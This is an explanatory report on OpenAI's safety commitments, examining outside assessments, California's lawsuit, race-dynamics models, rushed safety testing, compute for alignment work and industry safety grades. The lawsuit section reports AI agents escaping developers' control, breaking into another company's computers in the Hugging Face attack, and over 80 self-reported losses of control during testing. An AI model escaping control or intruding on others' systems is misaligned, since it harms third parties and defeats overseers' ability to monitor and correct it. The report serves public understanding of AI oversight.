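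Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, went further and questioned whether the assessments were independent, because OpenAI can approve team members and set different terms for each group. Goodfire's role looks more like help with research than an inspection, but the other three are examining claims that OpenAI would prefer to be true, and at least Apollo can publish conclusions the company dislikes.

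As thezvi notes, none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. They therefore won't establish how much compute OpenAI gives to alignment research or whether it has kept its 2023 pledge.

OpenAI could have refused the assessments, but its own commitments gave it strong reasons to go ahead. Besides Altman's promise, it had signed the White House agreement, in which AI companies accepted independent assessments of their safety controls. ITPro interprets OpenAI's mention of this agreement as an admission that political pressure had forced it to go ahead. But the agreement is nonbinding, and OpenAI wrote only that the assessments supported its commitments.

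### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on the day the company announced the assessors. The lawsuit almost certainly did not prompt the programme, since Balesni had seen OpenAI negotiating the terms weeks earlier. But Bonta had been investigating OpenAI since at least early September, so the company knew that the state was examining its safety practices.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI and its Foundation of misleading the public and developing advanced models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. It calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. The state argues that this conduct broke consumer protection law and created a public nuisance.

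In a statement on the case, Bonta blamed the attack on a company culture that he said put "growth and rapid model development" ahead of safety and accountability, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Leike had similarly complained in 2024 that OpenAI put products ahead of safety. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that both OpenAI and Anthropic were moving too fast to do things well.

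No court has ruled on the allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major developer had found, and that the company had cooperated with Bonta's office. He pointed to the technical reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. The state says OpenAI obstructed its investigation and discouraged employees from raising safety concerns, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

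OpenAI has conceded some of the facts, including the gap in its monitoring and the warning signs in May. The state also says OpenAI told it about losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are self-reported cases, not confirmed attacks. Some may have been minor.

The complaint is less convincing where it criticises OpenAI for removing protections from experimental models. Testers need to see a model without its safeguards to learn what it can do, and METR received such a version of GPT-5.6 Sol for its evaluation. OpenAI's mistake was running models like this without reliable isolation and close monitoring. That supports the claim of inadequate oversight, but it doesn't prove that growth caused it. Anthropic and Meta had similar incidents, some of which involved a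 contractor's error. A culture of haste or inexperience with a new kind of danger could explain the failures at all three companies.

OpenAI's record of disclosure is also mixed. On 16 September it published a framework for reporting such incidents and promised to lean towards openness even when unsure whether an incident mattered. Yet OpenAI and other developers often disclosed escapes weeks or months late, and sometimes only after outside researchers found them, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

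The penalties could be small. California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 cases as one violation by both OpenAI and the Foundation, the total would be about $400,000, or what OpenAI took in every five or six minutes during the third quarter of 2026. A court could count violations differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

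A court order on how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the money. OpenAI chose its current monitoring and isolation requirements and can relax them when they slow its research. If California wins such an order, some of the spending on those requirements would become mandatory.

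## Did OpenAI's lead, or the loss of it, shape what it gave to safety?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), published ten years before OpenAI's pledge, presents a mathematical model of a race between developers. In the model, a leader that knows how far ahead it is uses its whole advantage for safety. OpenAI's record only partly fits this model.

### The race model

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

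Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds instead, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the best team leads the runner-up by Δ. In equilibrium, when no team can gain by changing its own choice, the leader's level of safety is

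s = Δ ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster. To overtake it, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety below 0.2, so winning would be worth at most 0.2 to the runner-up. Letting the leader win is also worth 0.2, because the leader succeeds 40 percent of the time and the runner-up values that success at 0.5, so the runner-up has no reason to compete. If the leader were any safer, the runner-up would gain by overtaking it. If the lead grew to 0.5, the leader could be completely safe.

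Knowing about a lead can make disaster more likely. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, the paper's formulas give a 42 percent chance of disaster when both capabilities are public, 33 percent when each team knows only its own, and zero when neither knows either. When capabilities are public, the leader is far enough ahead to take full precautions only a quarter of the time. The rest of the time, it knows its rival is close and cuts its precautions to stay in front.

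Later work reaches a different conclusion about secrecy. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose a speed at every moment instead of making one choice, so each can respond to the other. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), hidden capabilities make it harder for these firms to keep to a slower pace. Secrecy can therefore reduce the danger if teams choose once but increase it if they are trying to cooperate over time.

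### Where OpenAI's case differs

The formula requires the leader to know how far ahead it is, and in 2023 OpenAI's managers could only guess. Outsiders disagreed about who was ahead. In May 2024, eleven weeks after Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index, Fortune (2024) still called GPT-4 the "gold standard".

The race in the formula also ends when somebody wins, whereas OpenAI released GPT-4 and immediately had to prepare its successor. If OpenAI had used its whole lead to make one model safer, it would have started on the next one with no lead over its rivals.

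*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) describes a race closer to OpenAI's situation. In its model, teams race over many rounds, and in each round they divide the income from their current products in proportion to their speed. If unsafe development is one and a half times as fast as safe development, a careless team competing with a careful one gets 60 percent of that income. Caution therefore lowers a developer's income in every round as well as its chance of winning the race.

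The 2013 model has no customers or investors, and each team starts with a given capability. OpenAI's capability depended on chips and staff, which it had to keep paying for with money from investors and customers. Its market lead could have funded more safety research, but it also meant the company had customers it could lose.

An experiment gives weak support to the idea that being ahead makes people more careful. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people who played a racing game in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices also gave a larger immediate payoff, but they increased the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying the race.

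The researchers had predicted before the experiment that players would respond to the level of risk and to their own attitudes to risk, but the data supported neither prediction. In an exploratory analysis, players were less likely to choose unsafe development the further ahead they were, provided both players had just chosen safe development. This result was statistically significant in only one of two full versions of the analysis. A bigger lead doesn't seem to have restrained players who had just made an unsafe choice. On average, winners had made more unsafe choices than losers.

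The opponent's last move predicted a player's behaviour more reliably than the size of the lead. Players were much more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. A volunteer in a short game is a poor proxy for a company, but the result suggests looking at how OpenAI reacted to its rivals' launches as well as at who was ahead.

### Safety resources and the size of the lead

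| Period | OpenAI's position | Rivals' moves | Safety resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 – March 2023 | No mass product at first, then ChatGPT's sudden success | No comparable model | About six months of outside tests for GPT-4 |
| July 2023 | Large capability and market leads | Claude 2, well behind GPT-4 | 20 percent pledge and a new team, perhaps already short of compute |
| November 2023 – February 2024 | Both leads intact until the last day of February | Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 on 29 February | First Preparedness Framework, but a worse compute shortage by most accounts |
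| May 2024 | Market lead, but no secure capability lead | Google's developer conference the day after OpenAI unveiled GPT-4o | One week of severe-risk tests; Superalignment dissolved |
| January – April 2025 | Usually first, by a small margin | DeepSeek's R1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | Only days for some testers of o3 |
| December 2025 | First place recently lost to Google | Gemini 3 | "Code red" over ChatGPT; effect on safety unknown |
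| August – September 2026 | Behind Anthropic in revenue, with no clear capability lead | Anthropic's rapid growth | Training pauses, wider monitoring and a withheld model |

OpenAI made its most ambitious safety promises when its lead was largest. It pledged compute to its Superalignment team and wrote its first rules for severe risks while GPT-4 was unmatched, as we would expect if a lead makes a company more cautious. But it was also refusing the team's requests for compute before any rival caught up.

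Testing time better fits the idea that OpenAI was more cautious while it led. The longest known period of outside testing came before GPT-4's release, and the two well-documented complaints about rushed tests came after Claude 3 Opus had overtaken GPT-4. However, OpenAI had planned GPT-4's long test before it had a lead, and its testers had better tools by 2025.

The events of 2026 are hard to reconcile with a simple link between OpenAI's lead and safety. GPT-4 led Claude 2 by 6.4 points on Epoch AI's index in 2023, but by June 2026 the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic were within about one point of each other. If safety were proportional to the lead, as in the formula, and enmity hadn't changed, safety should have fallen by at least 84 percent. Instead, OpenAI was probably spending much more on it by that autumn.

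This calculation assumes that points on an index measure the lead in the formula, which they may not. It also compares very different AI systems. In 2023 OpenAI could release a model after incomplete tests and rely on the model's weaknesses to limit the harm. By 2026 its models could break into another company's computers. The same caution then required far more resources, so higher spending doesn't prove that OpenAI had become more willing to give up speed.

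### OpenAI's reactions to rivals

OpenAI unveiled GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google was to open its annual developer conference. Palazzolo and Huang, in *OpenAI’s Impressive Engineering Feat with GPT-4o AKA ‘Her’*, thought the launch might have drawn some attention away from Google. If OpenAI picked the date for that reason, Google's schedule helped determine how long the safety testers had. OpenAI doesn't appear to have explained its choice, and it could have given the testers the model earlier without changing the date.

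After that launch, a member of the Preparedness team said the company was "rethinking our whole way of doing it", according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week to meet new product launch*. By late January 2025 OpenAI was in a hurry again. The Chinese startup DeepSeek had released R1, which people quickly compared with the leading American companies' models, and DeepSeek's app had reached first place in Apple's App Store.

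Altman called R1 impressive in a post on 28 January 2025 and added that "we will pull up some releases" (Business Standard, *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better*, 2025). This is the clearest public evidence that a competitor made OpenAI launch products sooner. Altman didn't name the releases or say what OpenAI would cut to bring them forward. OpenAI could have shortened safety tests, dropped features, or announced products that were almost ready.

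Later events suggest that safety work did suffer. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI released its Deep Research tool weeks before it published the system card, the document that reports a model's safety tests. The complaints from o3's testers came in April. This order of events is consistent with DeepSeek having caused the delay or the short tests, but does not prove it. OpenAI still led Epoch's index for most of those months, so it may have been reacting to how close its rivals were rather than to losing its lead.

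OpenAI responded more dramatically to Google's Gemini 3. On 1 December 2025, Altman sent staff a memo declaring a "code red" and calling for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Google had declared its own code red over ChatGPT three years earlier (Fortune, 2025). A week after the memo, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told a conference that a large part of the effort was to "push on the rate at which we see improvement" in its models (Fortune, 2025).

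Altman reportedly postponed work that included advertising and autonomous AI agents. Postponing agents may even have reduced some risks for a while. The code red is good evidence that OpenAI hurried when a rival overtook it, but not that safety work suffered, because the press reports don't establish that safety teams lost staff or chips to the surge.

### Chips and capital

ChatGPT's users needed the same kind of chips as the Superalignment team, which could explain the refused requests, but managers could have found the team's chips without taking any from ChatGPT. Gan (2026) writes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that a developer can find compute for safety by serving customers less or by slowing its research on more capable models. According to Gan, one leading developer's 2026 accounts show that at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to uses other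 than serving paying customers. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2024 is about 74 percent.

Chips were scarce, but Gan also quotes Anthropic's statement that demand for compute has historically exceeded what it had available. If leading developers are always short of chips, scarcity explains why managers had to refuse some teams, but not why they refused the safety team. OpenAI's records of flex requests could show whether scarcity explains those refusals. It would be a good explanation if managers turned down other research teams just as often and turned down more requests whenever ChatGPT use jumped, but not if they refused safety researchers more often than others.

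The need for capital is a broader explanation. A company that must keep raising money has to show investors growth, which new products provide more readily than alignment research. OpenAI's market lead didn't free it from that need, because growth required more chips each year. In June 2026, when it was valued at $852 billion, OpenAI filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*.

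OpenAI paused some training that August and gave up a planned release in September, both in the months before a share sale. If investors always pushed OpenAI to hurry, those months should have been the worst time for safety. But a second breach might have frightened investors more than a delay, so the need for capital can favour either speed or caution. Board papers and presentations to investors would be more informative than the dates of funding rounds, because they might show whether OpenAI had promised launch dates or revenue that left too little time or compute for safety.

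### Lost advocates and gradual release

The timing of the compute shortage best fits the loss of people who argued for safety. Most of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after Sutskever lost his influence in November 2023, when no rival had yet caught up. If the quarterly budgets show that the team's share of compute fell sharply then, and that other research teams' shares did not, internal politics mattered more than competition. If the team's share was already that low in September 2023, Sutskever's loss of influence explains much less.

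This explanation doesn't work as well for testing. Aleksander Mądry still led the Preparedness team when it had one week to test GPT-4o. Nearly all of OpenAI's original safety leaders had left by the time it paused training in 2026, so it could act without them. A public failure can apparently lead to resources that internal advocates couldn't get.

OpenAI also believes in iterative deployment, the idea that releasing AI gradually is a way to make it safe. A company that believes this will keep its tests fairly short whether its lead is large or small. OpenAI's 2025 testing rules, its withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o update, and its pauses after the Hugging Face breach all fit this pattern.

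The belief can't easily explain why OpenAI refused compute for experiments on large models, since those experiments would also have taught it what goes wrong. Nor can it easily explain Altman's response to DeepSeek. If OpenAI timed its releases only to learn from them safely, a competitor's success would have been no reason to bring them forward. Internal launch schedules from before and after R1 would show which dates moved and whether OpenAI also cut the time for tests.

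Several of these causes probably worked together. On the present evidence, internal politics and the priorities of research managers best explain the compute shortage, because it began while OpenAI was far ahead. Competition better explains the rushed tests, and OpenAI's belief in gradual release probably made short tests easier to accept. The breach and OpenAI's own rules on dangerous models explain most of what changed in August 2026.

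### Ratings of other developers

If the size of a lead largely determined how much a company gave to safety, OpenAI's rivals should have given less while they were behind. The best available comparison is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, in which outside experts grade companies against absolute standards. The summer 2026 edition covers 37 indicators.

*"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post, quotes the results of the first edition of the AI Safety Index. Fortune (2025) gives the grades from that December. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) has the latest scores, on a scale where a C is worth 2 and a B is worth 3.

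| Edition | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | C | D+ or lower | D+ or lower |
| December 2025 | C+ or C | C+ or C | C+ or C |
| July 2026 | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) |

Anthropic had the highest grade in 2024, when it had far fewer customers than OpenAI. But xAI and Mistral, which were also behind OpenAI, failed in 2026, and the reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. The companies behind OpenAI differed so much in their safety work that their position can't have been the main influence on it.

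OpenAI's grade improved as its lead shrank, which is weak evidence against the idea that a company needs a lead to be careful. The first edition came out in November 2024, so there is no grade for 2023, when OpenAI was furthest ahead. The experts work from published documents and a company survey, so they can more easily reward a well-written policy than check whether a team gets its chips. The 2026 grade also doesn't reflect the Hugging Face breach, which happened after evidence collection ended on 3 June.

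The weaknesses were similar across companies. No developer got more than a C− for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that could threaten humanity. The reviewers asked OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding the Safety Advisory Group. They also found it unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without its executives' agreement. Like OpenAI, Google was late with a safety report. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, its equivalent of a system card, and still hadn't published one by 9 April 2025, according to Fortune.

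Published research is harder to compare, because a count of papers gives a brief note the same weight as a year's work, and some useful safety research stays private. The Future of Life Institute ranked Anthropic first partly for its technical research. Such an advantage can move quickly between companies, as it did when Anthropic hired Leike and took up his old team's work on weak-to-strong generalization.

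### Promises to pause

By mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause if their systems became too dangerous, according to the Future of Life Institute. Some made the promise depend on what competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted this as a sign that the industry's voluntary safety system was eroding before governments had put a lasting alternative in place.

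Anthropic had presented itself as the careful company, but in February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the counterpart of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause for lack of adequate safeguards unless it had a significant lead. Anthropic was then behind OpenAI in revenue and on Epoch's index, so it had little reason to expect to pause under that rule.

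By April, Anthropic's annualized revenue had more than tripled since the start of the year, and by September one index ranked its best model first. It still didn't commit to slowing down alone. Anthropic filed in October to sell shares to the public, and thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found from the documents that it would accept outside evaluators but wanted any slowdown to cover the whole industry. Anthropic also warned in the filing that new models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

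A company can have good reasons not to pause alone. In Gan's model of competing developers, one company's restraint reduces the risk much less than a rule that binds all of them, because its rivals slow down only partly. In an invented scenario with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, three companies take 18 months to go from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field if they race, and 69 months if they follow a common rule. These numbers illustrate the argument and are not a forecast.

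Trust between competitors also matters. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes two firms whose research could cause a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. Either firm can stop and keep earning money from what it has already built. If the firms have little confidence that the other will act rationally, both race until the disaster happens. With more confidence, both may stop at once, though moderate confidence may not be enough. A promise to pause that depends on competitors makes sense here, but it gives the public little protection if every company is waiting for the others.

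### One company and leads in general

A large lead isn't enough to ensure that a developer supplies its safety researchers properly, since OpenAI refused the Superalignment team compute while GPT-4 was unmatched. OpenAI's spending in 2026 also shows that a developer doesn't have to cut safety resources after losing its lead.

OpenAI's history can't establish how much difference a lead usually makes. Between 2023 and 2026 the company lost its technical advantage, but it also replaced most of its board and its safety leaders, grew enormously, and began building much more dangerous systems. Nobody can observe what it would have done if only its lead had changed. Without a lead, it might have refused even more of its safety team's requests in 2023.

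OpenAI also does not represent every possible leader in AI. It depended on outside investors and sold products to the public, whereas a government laboratory with a similar lead would have had no customers to lose. Anthropic's policy suggests that even a company committed to caution might want a larger lead before acting on that commitment, but it does not specify how large.

A better test would compare many changes in the lead. Seventeen models held first place on Epoch's index between GPT-4 and June 2026. If developers published the date each group of testers received each model, researchers could see whether companies shortened testing after a rival moved ahead and lengthened it when they regained first place. Researchers would also have to account for how dangerous each model was, since a dangerous model needs longer tests regardless of who leads. But no model since GPT-4 has stayed first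 for even a third as long as GPT-4 did, so most of these comparisons would be between small leads.
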